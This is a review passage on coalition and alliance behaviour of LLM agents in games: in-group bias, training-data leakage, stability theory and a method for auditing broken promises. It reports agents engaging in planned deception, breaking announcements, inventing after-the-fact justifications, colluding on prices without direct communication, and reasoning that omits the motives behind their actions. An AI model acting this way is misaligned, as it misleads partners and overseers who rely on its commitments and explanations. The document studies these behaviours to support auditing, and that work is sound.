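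A label can also stand for a real common interest. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) had two teams of three agents play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Teammates who want the highest team score don't have the usual reason to defect against each other, because cooperating raises their total from 5 to 6 if the teammate cooperates and from 2 to 5 if the teammate defects.

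Agents running on Phi-4 cooperated 21 percent of the time when they had only individual scores, and 43 percent when they also played for a team and met both teammates and rivals. For Qwen3, the rate rose from 22 to 32 percent. Most of the additional cooperation was between teammates, as expected from the incentives. A third model, Cogito, cooperated more than the others throughout, and at similar rates with teammates and rivals. Tonini and Galke attribute the rise in cooperation to the combined effect of team rivalry and repeated play. But agents that played only for a team never met their teammates, so some of the rise may come from adding matches in which cooperation is rewarded.

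To settle the disagreement between the two 2026 experiments, researchers would have to run Leader Election with and without a private stake. They would also need to use the same models in both versions, because the two experiments used entirely different ones. Each agent could earn extra points if a particular candidate wins, with that candidate drawn at random from outside the agent's own group. The draw should be separate for each agent because if everyone earned points from the same candidate, agents could easily coordinate on that candidate, and the blocs might disappear for that reason alone.

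If Chen's account applies here, the blocs should weaken when voting by label loses an agent points, and return when agents have read about an earlier election in which everyone voted by label. If the blocs stay as strong despite the lost points, and the agents have read no such history, then the label itself makes agents vote together, an effect that didn't appear in Chen's task.

Another version could test the convenience explanation by keeping the labels, removing the stake and naming one agent as the default candidate. If agents use labels only to coordinate their votes, most should vote for the default candidate whatever its label. If agents are loyal to their group, those whose label differs from the candidate's should resist.

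### Believing one's own side

Agents can also vote alike because they believe members of their own group more readily. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Truth or Tribe* with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B. Each agent had a one-sentence persona, such as a software engineer who values logic. The agent answered a question alone, heard different answers from two peers, one with a similar persona and one with a dissimilar one, and then answered again.

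When both peers were wrong, agents tended to adopt the similar peer's mistake. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, GPT-4o followed the similar peer 4.3 percentage points more often than the dissimilar one when the two were about equally similar to it, and 20.8 points more often when their similarity to it differed most. At that greatest difference, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 52.8 percent with both peers wrong to 58.0 percent when the dissimilar peer was right and 87.0 percent when the similar peer was right.

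Lei and colleagues interpret this as loyalty overriding truth, but a persona can also indicate competence. In their printed example, the software engineer hears from a data scientist who emphasises analytical thinking and an artist who prefers intuition to technical analysis. Trusting the data scientist on a technical question may be sensible. The personas come from a large and varied collection, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. A test could keep the same two peers but make the engineer an artist. If the agent then trusted the artist more than the data scientist, similarity would be the likely reason.

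Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, used labels that say much less about competence. They gave 12 open-weight models questions that each model had already answered correctly on its own, along with the answers of seven other participants, who all gave the same wrong answer. The models adopted it in 13.3 percent of cases when the participants had no labels. The rate depended on who the participants were supposed to be:

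| Labels | Majority from the model's own group | Majority from another group |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Arbitrary colour | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |

For model families, the clearer effect is distrust of outsiders. The drop to 6.9 percent is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007), while the rise to 16.4 percent might be (p = 0.09). Soffer and colleagues point out that the rise is clear without Llama-3.2-3B, a small model that yielded to unlabelled majorities far more often than the others. That may be a good reason to exclude it, but a result that depends on excluding a model after seeing the data is weaker evidence than a planned comparison. The other family was always GPT, so the models may have distrusted GPT in particular, but the result for colours makes a more general distrust of outsiders likely.

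Models followed a wrong majority from their own family more often when one of the seven gave the correct answer under another family's label (21.6 percent of the time) than when nobody dissented. In a mixed group, a correct objection from another developer's agent could therefore make agents more likely to side with a wrong majority from their own family.

These models had to answer without reasoning first. When Soffer and colleagues let them reason, the models followed unlabelled majorities in only 6.7 percent of cases, and the differences between model families were no longer statistically significant. Reasoning seems to help most when the agent can work out the answer for itself and doesn't have to decide whom to support.

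In Del Giudice and colleagues' experiments, agents often formed blocs despite reasoning at length, even in a version of Leader Election with correct answers. In that version, the group answered a graduate-level science question by electing a leader, whose answer counted for everyone. With nine agents, showing the true model families reduced the success rate from 82 to 75 percent. Some of these groups may have failed because they never elected a leader, not because they chose a wrong answer.

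In one printed run, however, the label contributed to a wrong answer. A Qwen agent that had the right answer voted for another Qwen agent with a wrong one, reasoning that Qwen models are usually reliable. A round later, after hearing the same wrong answer from two Qwen agents, it adopted that answer. The agent it had voted for then won the election with seven of the nine votes.

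## Does alliance behaviour come from strategic reasoning or from training data?

The Qwen agent that voted for another Qwen agent whose answer was wrong may have been weighing evidence, or it may have been repeating a pattern of group loyalty from its training texts. The prompt may also have led to the vote, because it listed each agent's model family, and a model that tends to use everything in its prompt would use the family names in some way.

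Obedience to the prompt's wording could also explain alliance behaviour in most of the experiments so far, as could incentives or training priors. An agent may be doing what the text asks for or hints at, for instance seeking allies because one of the actions in the harness is named "collude".

### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations predict different results in a counterfactual test.

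| What changes | Reasoning about incentives | Training prior | Obedience to wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | The agent switches when another ally becomes more useful | It mostly behaves as usual | It keeps doing what the instructions ask |
| Names of players or countries | No change | Change, if the names have associations | No change, unless the instructions refer to the names |
| A familiar game becomes an unfamiliar one | It still finds useful allies, if it can do the calculation | It falls back on general habits, such as agreeing | It relies even more on the instructions |
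| The record of earlier rounds, which the researcher scripts | Change, if the record helps to predict what others will do | It continues the pattern, whether or not that helps | Change, if the prompt presents the record as a guide |
| Wording, with the same rules and payoffs | No change | Little change | Change |

These predictions assume that only one explanation applies, and a single test rarely rules out two. Rewritten prompts made models attack far more often in Diplomacy. Obedience to the prompt would explain this, but the new wording may also have helped the models understand what the game rewards.

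### Are agents repeating published results?

A training prior can be as general as a tendency to be polite or as specific as the outcome of a published experiment. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the results researchers hope to see emerge may already be in the models' training data. They criticise an experiment on conventions in which randomly paired agents each picked a letter. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Over many rounds with changing partners, whole populations settled on one letter, although no agent had instructions to bring this about.

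Barrie and Törnberg showed the simulation's rules to 14 models, ten times each. They asked whether the setup resembled a known theory, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and answered that an agent should repeat a successful choice, and many predicted that everyone would converge. The agents could therefore be reproducing research from their training data, and their behaviour would look the same if they weren't. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation's code deletes an agent's other options after a match, which makes agreement more likely from the start.

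Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), who ran the experiments, answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that recall can't explain what the populations did. When they asked models whether they were facing one player or a whole population, the models always answered one player. An agent that believed this and followed the textbook advice would stick to the first letter that worked. Different pairs would then get stuck on different letters, and the population would never agree.

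They also point to two group effects. Populations favoured some letters over others even when the same agents showed no preference on their own. A small minority that always gave a different answer could also overturn an established convention, although a model that knew the textbook advice should have kept to the convention.

The reply convincingly answers the claim that the models were recalling a published result. But each agent may still follow a simple rule learned in training, such as repeating what worked recently, and the group's result may come from how these rules interact. The favoured letters and the strength of the preference also differed between models, presumably because of their training, even if no model had read about these preferences.

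Much of the reply doesn't carry over to alliances. The letters in the naming game are interchangeable, so an agent couldn't have learned from training text which one would win. Potential allies are rarely interchangeable, and any model's training data includes Britain siding with France. An agent in the naming game also has no information that a population exists, while a Diplomacy agent has access to the whole board and the game's name. The reply works best for the elections among agents with arbitrary colours, since a model couldn't have learned from any text that teal agents should back agent_3. Even there, it may have learned that people favour their own group.

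The result about committed minorities shows that agents respond to what others do instead of following a fixed script. Researchers can test this in any alliance game by fixing one player's moves in advance. But an agent that merely copied its recent partners would also respond, so this test alone can't show that agents reason strategically.

Barrie and Törnberg's recognition test is less useful for studying alliances. As Flint Ashery and colleagues note, a model can recognise a game without relying on what it has read about it. Any capable model recognises Diplomacy, so asking it to identify the game would not show whether it is reasoning strategically or repeating what it has read. Flint Ashery and colleagues concede that leakage from training data may spoil experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects. In their informal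 tests in 2024, most models' responses cited the literature as the basis for their choices. This matters for alliances because coalition bargaining is much closer to splitting a sum than to picking a letter.

### Situations the model cannot have read about

Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a completely new game, though they doubt that researchers can easily find one that is both new and interesting. Another approach is to use events that happened after the models' training ended. Li, Li and Zhou did this in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), using the war on Iran that began in February 2026. They picked 11 moments from the first days of the war, gave models only the news published before each one and asked 42 questions whose answers they could check later.

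The models did more than extrapolate from recent events. An earlier war in June 2025 had stayed limited, but several models argued that Iran's position had changed and that it would now retaliate harder. When asked whether NATO would join, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned that the alliance decides by consensus and that Turkey and Hungary would probably block it. But overall, the models were more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics involving many actors, such as alliance politics.

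This design prevents the models from recalling the outcome, but they can still recall general ideas, such as how deterrence works. They also read up to about 120,000 tokens of news per question, so some of their arguments may have come from commentators in those articles. The models were forecasting what others would do and never had to choose an ally themselves.

### How often simulations give the answer away

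A systematic audit suggests that recognisable experiments and leading prompts are common. The September 2026 update of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) checks 576 simulations from 350 papers against the six criteria in its acronym. The table shows the percentage of simulations that met each criterion, where the papers gave enough detail to judge.

| Criterion | Requirement | All | Strategic games | Negotiation |
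|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or role | 85.4 | 80.2 | 96.2 |
| Interaction | Agents respond to each other, not to figures supplied by the researcher | 92.6 | 92.3 | 100.0 |
| Memory | Agents carry information from one round to the next | 83.5 | 86.8 | 96.0 |
| Minimal control | The prompt doesn't steer agents towards the expected result | 46.7 | 45.7 | 52.2 |
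| Unawareness | Models can't tell which experiment they are in | 37.7 | 17.3 | 52.2 |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data on real people | 36.1 | 32.3 | 15.4 |

Only 14 simulations met all six criteria, and 91.1 percent clearly failed at least one. Social deduction games did especially badly on steering, where 13.3 percent met the criterion, and on recognition, where 6.7 percent did.

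The researchers tested for unawareness by showing the original instructions to six recent models, which identified the experiment 65.2 percent of the time, compared with 50.8 percent for older models in a pilot. The researchers conclude that the problem grows with capability. That is plausible, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, so the two rates come from different sets of experiments. The figures on steering are also rough, because the same six models judged the prompts and agreed only moderately with human judges on 33 simulations (average Cohen's kappa of 0.49).

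The researchers also repeated five published experiments with the flaws removed. In one, about how fake news spreads, the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias. Without that instruction, the share of agents who believed the news fell from 56 to 33 percent. This is strong evidence that the agents had been following the instruction, which they had also repeated word for word in their reasoning.

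Another of the five experiments concerns alliances directly. According to social balance theory, three parties are balanced if all are friends, if all are enemies, or if two friends share an enemy. The theory predicts that people drop a friend who befriends their enemy. When the prompt listed who liked whom, 60.7 percent of the groups of three ended up balanced, and agents often cited the theory in their reasoning. When agents had to work out the relationships from conversation, and the prompt no longer hinted at the theory, the share fell to 34.4 percent. Agents then tended to stay friends with two agents who were each other's enemies.

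*The PIMMUR Principles* takes this as evidence that the models were acting out a theory they had recognised. The drop supports this, but the original 60.7 percent was not good evidence of balance. Three relationships that can each be friendly or hostile form eight patterns, five of which count as balanced, so 62.5 percent of groups would be balanced if each relationship were equally likely to be friendly or hostile. The lower figure is more informative because it suggests that the models tend to keep everyone as a friend, which would also explain why models in Cooperate to Compete gave so much away.

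The six criteria are meant for simulations used to draw conclusions about people. The researchers exclude studies concerned only with how a group of machines behaves, including most of the war games, so failing the profile or realism criterion doesn't invalidate those studies. But the steering and recognition criteria still matter for explaining why the machines behave as they do.

### Games whose solution is known

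If a game has a known solution, researchers can check whether a model finds it. In a two-player game, a solution, or Nash equilibrium, is a pair of strategies where neither player could gain by changing only their own. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, in this way. The model answered perfectly on famous games. The researchers then gave it tables of random payoffs for two players with opposed interests and asked how often each player should choose each move.

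The model got close to a solution in 34 percent of games with two moves per player, 18 percent with three and 2 percent with five, even though only the best of its four attempts at each game counted. The crude rule of always choosing the move with the best worst-case outcome succeeded in 72 percent of the two-move games. Showing the model solved examples lowered its success rate on those games from 34 to 10 percent. Nie and colleagues conclude that it had been matching names to remembered answers.

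The random games may also be harder than the famous ones, because many of them require mixing moves in exact proportions. Giving the model the same payoffs with and without a famous name would separate the effect of difficulty from that of familiarity. The strongest current models would almost certainly do much better on such small payoff tables. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a model has worked out the incentives just because it plays a well-known game skilfully.

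But after further training on solved games with two or three moves, the same model succeeded in 61 percent of games with five moves, a size it had never trained on. So training can also teach a model to calculate, at least approximately.

### Do agents find stable groups?

Two players with opposed interests have no reason to form an alliance. Guo and colleagues provide the closest equivalent for groups, using six agents, two each running on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. Each agent has scores for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. In each round, the harness shows every agent the current groups and prompts it to state whether it would rather stay or move. One agent may then move. An episode ends when no agent wants to move or after 30 rounds.

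The researchers compared several ways of asking. Their own prompt takes the agent through five steps:

1. List what the members of each group are good at.
2. Look for gaps and overlaps in their skills.
3. Estimate how well each group would do the task.
4. Estimate the cost of coordinating a group of that size.
5. State which group it prefers.

To check whether the final partition was Nash-stable, they asked each agent about every alternative group three times and took the majority answer.

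| Method | Stable partitions | Same answer when asked again |
|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 28.3% | – |
| Direct question | 41.8% | 64% |
| Rule: join the group with the highest immediate share | 52.1% | 71% |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 74% |
| Majority of several reasoning attempts | 62.7% | 79% |
| Five-step prompt | 73.2% | 86% |

Guo and colleagues credit the game-theoretic content of the five steps. The agents' preferences also correlated more strongly with the calculated value of the groups under this prompt (0.71 instead of 0.58), which is some evidence that they paid attention to payoffs. But stability here depends only on what agents say they prefer, so agents that always answered "stay" would make every partition stable without any reasoning.

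The published payoffs reveal a bigger problem. A group's value is the average of its best scores in the three skills, minus a coordination cost, and its *k* members share this value equally:

$$\text{share} = \frac{1}{k}\left(\frac{\text{maths}+\text{facts}+\text{logic}}{3} - 0.15\,k^{1.3}\right)$$

The weakest agent working alone has an average score of 0.66 and a cost of 0.15, so it earns 0.51. Even if a pair had the best score of all six agents in every skill, its average would be 0.76 and its cost 0.37, which leaves about 0.20 for each member. Members of larger groups earn even less. Every agent therefore earns most by working alone, and the only partition that is stable on payoffs is six groups of one.

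The agents instead formed groups of about two members on average. This may not be a failure to follow incentives, because the printed prompt has agents estimate the coordination cost without giving its value. They may have preferred company because they couldn't know how large that cost was. The rule in the third row should also have led every agent to stay alone and produced a stable result every time, so the experiment may not have used the formula exactly as printed.

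### What the stability theorems promise

Guo and colleagues prove that a stable partition exists, and that agents can reach it by moving one at a time, under four assumptions:

- Any two different payoffs for an agent differ by at least some amount δ.
- Every move that helps the agent who moves also raises the total value of all groups.
- Replacing a member with a more capable one never lowers a group's value.
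- Agents reliably notice differences larger than ε, and ε is less than half of δ.

Each move raises the total, and the total can take only a limited number of values, so the moves must eventually stop, at which point nobody wants to move.

The experiment doesn't meet the last condition. Guo and colleagues put δ at about 0.08, so ε would have to be below 0.04, but they estimate ε at 0.14 to 0.22 for the three models. By their own formula, δ should be only 0.003, because the first agent would earn 0.182 with the second and 0.185 with the third.

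For such imperfect agents, they instead offer a lower limit on the chance of stability. The limit is about 0.35 (0.86⁵ × 0.98¹⁰ × 0.90) if agents face about five hard decisions that they answer consistently 86 percent of the time and ten easy ones at 98 percent, and if consistent agents have a 90 percent chance of reaching a stable partition. However, the 90 percent comes from the experiment. The theory guarantees only 38 percent, which lowers the limit to about 0.15.

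Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis by the first author of the coalition paper, gives a simpler limit. With *n* agents, the chance of a stable partition is at least

$$1 - n\varepsilon - \eta.$$

Here ε is the chance that an agent makes a mistake it could have avoided by looking a couple of steps ahead, and η is the chance that looking only that far misses something important. If ε is 0.05 and η is 0.02, the limit is 1 − 0.40 − 0.02 = 0.58 for eight agents and 1 − 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.18 for 16. With 20 agents the limit falls below zero, so it no longer guarantees anything.

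Large groups may still hold together, because the formula describes the worst case. It adds up the agents' chances of error as if no two agents ever erred in the same episode. If their errors were independent, all 16 agents would avoid errors in 44 percent of episodes, and copies of one model that err in the same episodes could do better still. But guaranteeing 16 agents the same 0.58 as eight would require halving each agent's error rate.

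The error rate in real models may be well above 0.05. For the related problem of designing auctions and similar mechanisms, Guo estimates an upper limit of 0.157 for GPT-4. With that value, the guarantee is 0.04 for six agents, and there is no guarantee for seven.

The measured rates also fall as the number of agents grows, from 82.3 percent with four agents to 57.2 percent with ten. Results for larger groups are unclear, because the 73.2 percent figure comes from games with four, eight and 16 agents according to the thesis, but from games with six according to the paper.

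### What written reasoning can show about motive

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), which reports on prisoner's dilemma tournaments, gives three reasons to think that models reason rather than remember: they faced situations that no earlier tournament contained, different models had different styles, and their written explanations tracked how opponents played. The novelty of the situations is a fair point, but different training would also produce different styles, and the explanations support the claim only if they reflect what drove the models' choices.

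*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Chaipat, Das and Dube, 2026) tested this in 250 games of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 played against opponents with fixed strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the model's last move. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers measured which opponent the model had inferred it was facing and how the model was likely to act. They also deleted single sentences to see whether the rest of the reasoning changed.

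The reasoning did matter. The model usually formed a view of its opponent first and chose a move only near the end, after a median of 98 percent of its reasoning text. In one game against an opponent that always cooperated, it cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23, as a player would after realising that the opponent never retaliates.

But the model's written reasoning left things out. In one round, the researchers could detect the idea of exploitation in the model's internal activity 605 tokens before the word appeared in its reasoning. The model could also play well without correctly analysing its opponent. Against an opponent that moved at random, it identified the strategy only 26 percent of the time but gave the best move an average probability of 87 percent, because it tended to defect when unsure.

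Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found a similar gap in three larger open-weight models. They trained simple programs to read hidden facts about a game, such as an opponent's card, from a model's internal activity. In four of five comparisons, these readings were more accurate than the model's answers to questions about the same facts. The models often failed to use this information, and in about 95 percent of games they would have earned more by acting optimally on it. In the main repeated games, though, the models had to answer with a single letter, and they might have done better if they could have reasoned first.

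An agent's stated belief, its internal information and its action can all differ. If an agent writes that it trusts Germany and then attacks, it may have lied or failed to act on what it believed. When GPT-5.2 wrote in a simulated crisis that it wanted to preserve the credibility of its alliances, this showed only that the idea was available to it. Deleting that sentence and letting the model continue would test whether the idea affected its choice.

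Written reasoning is more useful as evidence of recognition. An agent that cites balance theory when choosing friends has clearly recognised the theory, but an agent may also recognise it without mentioning it.

### Different models, different explanations

The balance between strategy and habit also seems to differ between models. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 well-known games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The prompt stated the number of rounds, so a player could defect in the last round without risking retaliation.

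| Model | Cooperation before the last round | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Almost always at the start, then declining | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% at the start, above 54% through round nine | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Below 3% in every round | Below 3% |

People typically cooperate in 10 to 20 percent of final rounds. Affonso suggests that Claude treats cooperation as valuable in itself, but allows that it may not think ahead to the end of the game. In either case, the payoffs don't explain its last move, so this is one of the clearer signs of a training prior. Gemini's sudden change could come from a strategy of building trust only while doing so improves its score, or from repeating advice in its training data to defect in the last round. Making cooperation the better choice in the last round would help distinguish these explanations, because only a model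 repeating that advice would still defect.

All 25 models faced the same payoffs and similar prompts, so the differences must come largely from the models themselves. The less cooperative models don't necessarily reason better, since two models could calculate equally well but pursue different goals, such as maximising their own points or the total.

The tendencies also changed between model versions. Cooperation fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 percent for GPT-5 Mini, and rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, so an explanation that fits one model may not fit its successor.

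### Weighing the earlier results

The table lists the explanation each result favours and the main reason for doubt. "Not incentives" means the agents seem to have ignored their payoffs, but the result does not show what they followed instead.

| Result | Favours | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy models broke promises of support more than promises of neutrality | Incentives | Support orders are easier to get wrong |
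| GPT-5 played Diplomacy much better when told to be aggressive | Wording | The prompt may have made the goal clearer |
| Models gave away troops and accepted first offers in Cooperate to Compete | Training prior | They may have misjudged what troops were worth |
| Models in So Long Sucker attacked each other more than the human who usually won | Not incentives | They may have lost track of the board |
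| Legislators from party lists almost always followed their party | Wording | The prompt also gave them a motive, since they owed the party their seats |
| Voters moved to the leading parties even under proportional representation | Training prior | Some switching makes sense there too |
| GPT-4.1 rarely offered a compromise even when it needed every vote | Not incentives | There were only 12 games |
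| The simulated United States sought allies when its profile described a confident public | Wording | Public support may change what a country can gain |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 spared the United States after a swap of names | Training prior | All runs used one scenario |
| Blocs formed around arbitrary colours | Training prior | Colours help agents to coordinate |
| Labels mattered less when generosity cost points | Incentives | Agents also had fewer points to give away |
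| Agents copied favouritism from an invented history | Training prior | Some were repaying past generosity |

The evidence that agents respond to incentives is strongest where the payoffs are few and the prompt states them plainly, as in Chen's task with labels and points. Priors are easiest to see when names or social cues are present and the payoffs give no reason to respond to them. Wording probably has some effect in every row, since every agent learned about its situation from a prompt. Few of the experiments changed only the payoffs, which would be the most informative test of strategic reasoning.

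### Where the explanations cannot be separated

Better experiments would resolve many of these doubts, but not all, because the learned pattern is sometimes also the best strategy. In repeated games, for example, a player who returns favours and punishes betrayal often does well, and the training texts recommend this behaviour. As long as the payoffs favour it, a model that reasons strategically will make the same moves as one that repeats what it learned. Researchers can tell the two apart only by finding a case where the familiar advice is wrong.

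If a learned pattern is flexible enough, the question of whether a model is reasoning or following its training has no clear answer. After extra training, the model that Nie and colleagues studied could approximately solve games it had never seen. Its skill came from training, but it also responded to the payoffs. People are similar. Barrie and Törnberg cite research showing that economics students are more likely than others to reach the equilibrium in coordination games, and few would say that these students aren't reasoning.

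At some point, responding to incentives also becomes the same thing as following instructions. A person who plays for money wants the money before the game starts, but an agent values armies or supply centres because the prompt tells it to win, so a researcher has to change the text to change its payoffs. If the agent switches allies when the text assigns more points to a different region, it is both responding to an incentive and following an instruction, and rerunning the game cannot separate the two. A researcher can still test whether the agent responds to the size of the payoff or only to emphatic words, for example by stating the same number of points in plain and in urgent language.

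## How can coalition behaviour be audited?

An auditor needs to find out how often a particular model, in a particular harness, breaks agreements or joins blocs, and what changes those rates. This doesn't require settling whether the model reasons or follows its training. Researchers have already tried out most of the parts of such an audit, and an auditor could combine them in seven steps.

### Step 1: Record every promise and sort the breaches

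An audit that checks only outcomes can miss differences in how agents behave. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran auctions in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by misstating what the item is worth to them. With both Llama models they tested, the bidder who valued the item most won in all 30 auctions. But the winner bid exactly its true value in all 30 auctions with one model and in only one with the other.

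For each promise, an auditor needs the exact words, the agent's private plan at the time, everything the agent learned before acting, the action it chose and what the harness did with that action. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of simulated agent communities, usably defines betrayal as accepting an ally and later clearly harming it, contradicting earlier commitments. An AI annotator applies this definition and has to quote the log as evidence. But it reads only three days of the log at a time, so it could miss an agent breaking a day-one promise on day ten.

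The next task is to sort the breaches. Suppose that in spring, Germany promises Italy that its army in Tyrolia will support Italy's attack on Trieste in the autumn. In the autumn, Italy attacks without support and fails. The log could show any of four things:

| Type of breach | Germany's plan when it promised | What happened in between | Germany's autumn order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned deception | Attack Venice | Nothing relevant | Attack Venice |
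| Change of mind | Support Italy | Nothing new, but Germany decides that Venice is worth more than the alliance | Attack Venice |
| Changed circumstances | Support Italy | France moves next to Munich, a German supply centre | Return to Munich |
| Plain error | Support Italy | Nothing relevant | Support the Italian army in holding Venice, which is void because that army is moving |

An auditor can tell planned deception from a change of mind only by seeing the agent's plan. The harness has to save that plan before the agent sends its message, because the agent may invent an explanation later. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a game about sharing a lake. They assigned each model an announcement, told it that it had made that announcement, and let it choose how many fish to catch. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was assigned an announcement of zero and took five fish.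 It explained that it had announced zero "to encourage others to catch more", although it had never chosen that announcement.

The same experiment shows how errors can be counted as lies. One Qwen model argued for sticking to its announcement, concluded that catching zero fish was best, and then caught five. In about half of the 20,428 broken announcements, the model's reasoning didn't mention the announcement, so an auditor often can't classify a breach from the reasoning alone.

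In their repeated games, Shi and colleagues record the plan in advance. In one game, five diners split a bill equally. Each diner's payoff is 3 if all order the cheap dish, 2 if all order the expensive one, and 6.8 for a diner who alone orders the expensive one. GPT-5.2 broke its announcement 97 percent of the time, and had nearly always planned to. In another game, where someone has to volunteer to prevent a loss for everyone, it broke 29 percent of its announcements and had planned fewer than one in twenty of those breaches.

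Shi and colleagues call unplanned breaches impulsive, whether the agent simply changed its mind or responded to changed circumstances. Their agents hear each other's announcements before acting, and an agent that learns another will volunteer has a good reason to withdraw.

An agent may also use a change in circumstances as an excuse. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulated an office where agents divide up work on behalf of employees. In one test, Alice privately wants to avoid Bob because of repeated harassment. A colleague asks whether she is free at 4 p.m., and Bob then proposes a meeting at the same time. In 8 of 10 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol cited the colleague's request as a fixed reason Alice couldn't work with Bob. When Alice had no wish to avoid him, the agents usually asked the colleague to choose another time. An auditor could make a similar comparison for the Trieste negotiation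 by rerunning it without the French move. If Germany still abandoned Italy, the threat to Munich wasn't the reason.

The log should also show who was harmed by each breach. Llama 4 Maverick broke 98 percent of its announcements in the diner game, mostly by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. All five copies of the model scored nearly 3 points each, the best result they could share. This counts as planned deception under Shi and colleagues' scheme, but it would be odd to call it a betrayal when it harmed no one.

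### Step 2: Rotate seats, roles and opponents

In Diplomacy, a model's results can depend more on which power it plays than on how it behaves. Playing France instead of Russia helped Cicero far more than being able to talk did. Duffy and colleagues counted broken promises only for models playing France, and found that they broke promises to immediate neighbours more often than to other powers. A power with many neighbours could therefore look disloyal whichever model plays it.

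An agent's score also depends on its opponents. In the diner game, a single Claude Opus 4.6 agent earned 2.00 points per round among four GPT-5.2 agents and 5.99 among four Llama agents. Shi and colleagues explain that Llama tends to order the cheap dish when others announce it, while Claude and GPT treat announcements as mere talk. A single Llama agent among four GPT agents earned 0.82 when it announced first and 0.23 when it announced last, so hearing the others first didn't protect it.

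When two Llama agents play with three GPT agents, the published result reverses, and the Llama agents earn 2.85 points more than the others. They could earn that much only if the GPT agents often ordered the cheap dish, which GPT agents never did when playing among themselves. Having a partner may have changed how the agents played, or the two models may have been swapped in the results table. An auditor would have to check the logs before reporting either explanation.

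A simple design is to play each starting position with one model, then replay it with another model in the same seat against the same opponents. In Diplomacy, testing two models in all seven seats takes 14 games. In party talks, the auditor should also rotate the formateur, since writing the draft may give a party an advantage.

An audit should use games with incentives like those of the job the agent will do, because how often a model breaks its announcements can depend on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its announcements in a game that rewards the group according to its least hard-working member, but broke 62 percent of its announcements in the volunteering game. A single loyalty score would hide this difference. (The paper's summary gives a range of 0 to 98.6 percent for one model, but the two figures come from different models.)

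### Step 3: Change one thing at a time

Counterfactual tests show what a breach depends on. In the Trieste negotiation, an auditor could make these changes in separate runs:

| Change | Example | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Tell Germany that Italy runs on the same model, or on a different one | Greater loyalty to its own kind |
| Names | Give all powers and provinces invented names | A different choice of ally |
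| Payoffs | Remove the supply centre from Venice | Fewer attacks on Italy, now that there is less to gain |
| Wording | Rephrase the instructions but keep the rules | Any change at all |
| History | Replace Italy's record of kept promises with one of broken promises | Less willingness to help Italy |
| Length | Announce that the game ends this autumn, not in ten years | More betrayal once Italy can't retaliate |

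An auditor should change one condition at a time, because if two change together, nobody can tell which one mattered. The headline comparison in So Long Sucker, for example, changed both the length of the game and whether players could talk. The auditor should also run the unchanged version twice to see how much results vary by chance. But testing changes one at a time can miss how they interact. In Chen's experiment, group labels had much less effect when being generous meant losing points, so changes that matter separately are also worth testing together.

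Each test should track several outcomes, because an instruction that reduces leaks can also increase deception. In the main version of the office simulation, Alice and Carol both want to avoid Bob, but one of them has to work with him. Taraz and colleagues varied how strongly the prompt told agents to keep private matters private. The share of agents that revealed the wish to avoid Bob fell from 71 percent with no such instruction to 29 percent with an ordinary one and 1 percent with a strict one. But the share that avoided deception also fell, from 38 percent to about 20 percent under both instructions.

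A single rewording may not be enough. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used four different words for each attitude they gave their models. For example, they asked for equal numbers of "altruistic", "benevolent", "collective" and "prosocial" strategies, so that no result depended on one word.

The number of rounds audited can also change the result. In the diner game, Claude Opus 4.6 broke its announcement every time in the first round but only 6 percent of the time in the second. In the volunteering game, GPT-5.2's rate rose from 10 percent in the first round to more than 30 percent by the fourth. An audit of only the first round would have made Claude look much less reliable than it was over ten rounds, and GPT-5.2 more reliable.

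### Step 4: Measure the group as well as the individual

Agents that do well alone can still make poor decisions as a group. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic Frontier Red Team, 2026) describes groups of four agents that had to choose between two options. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with only 17 to 36 percent for groups on the other models.

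The same report shows why an auditor can't rely on messages to find blocs. Three to eight agents sold goods that cost each of them the same amount. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They also matched each other's prices to the penny when they had no direct communication, by reading the public listings.

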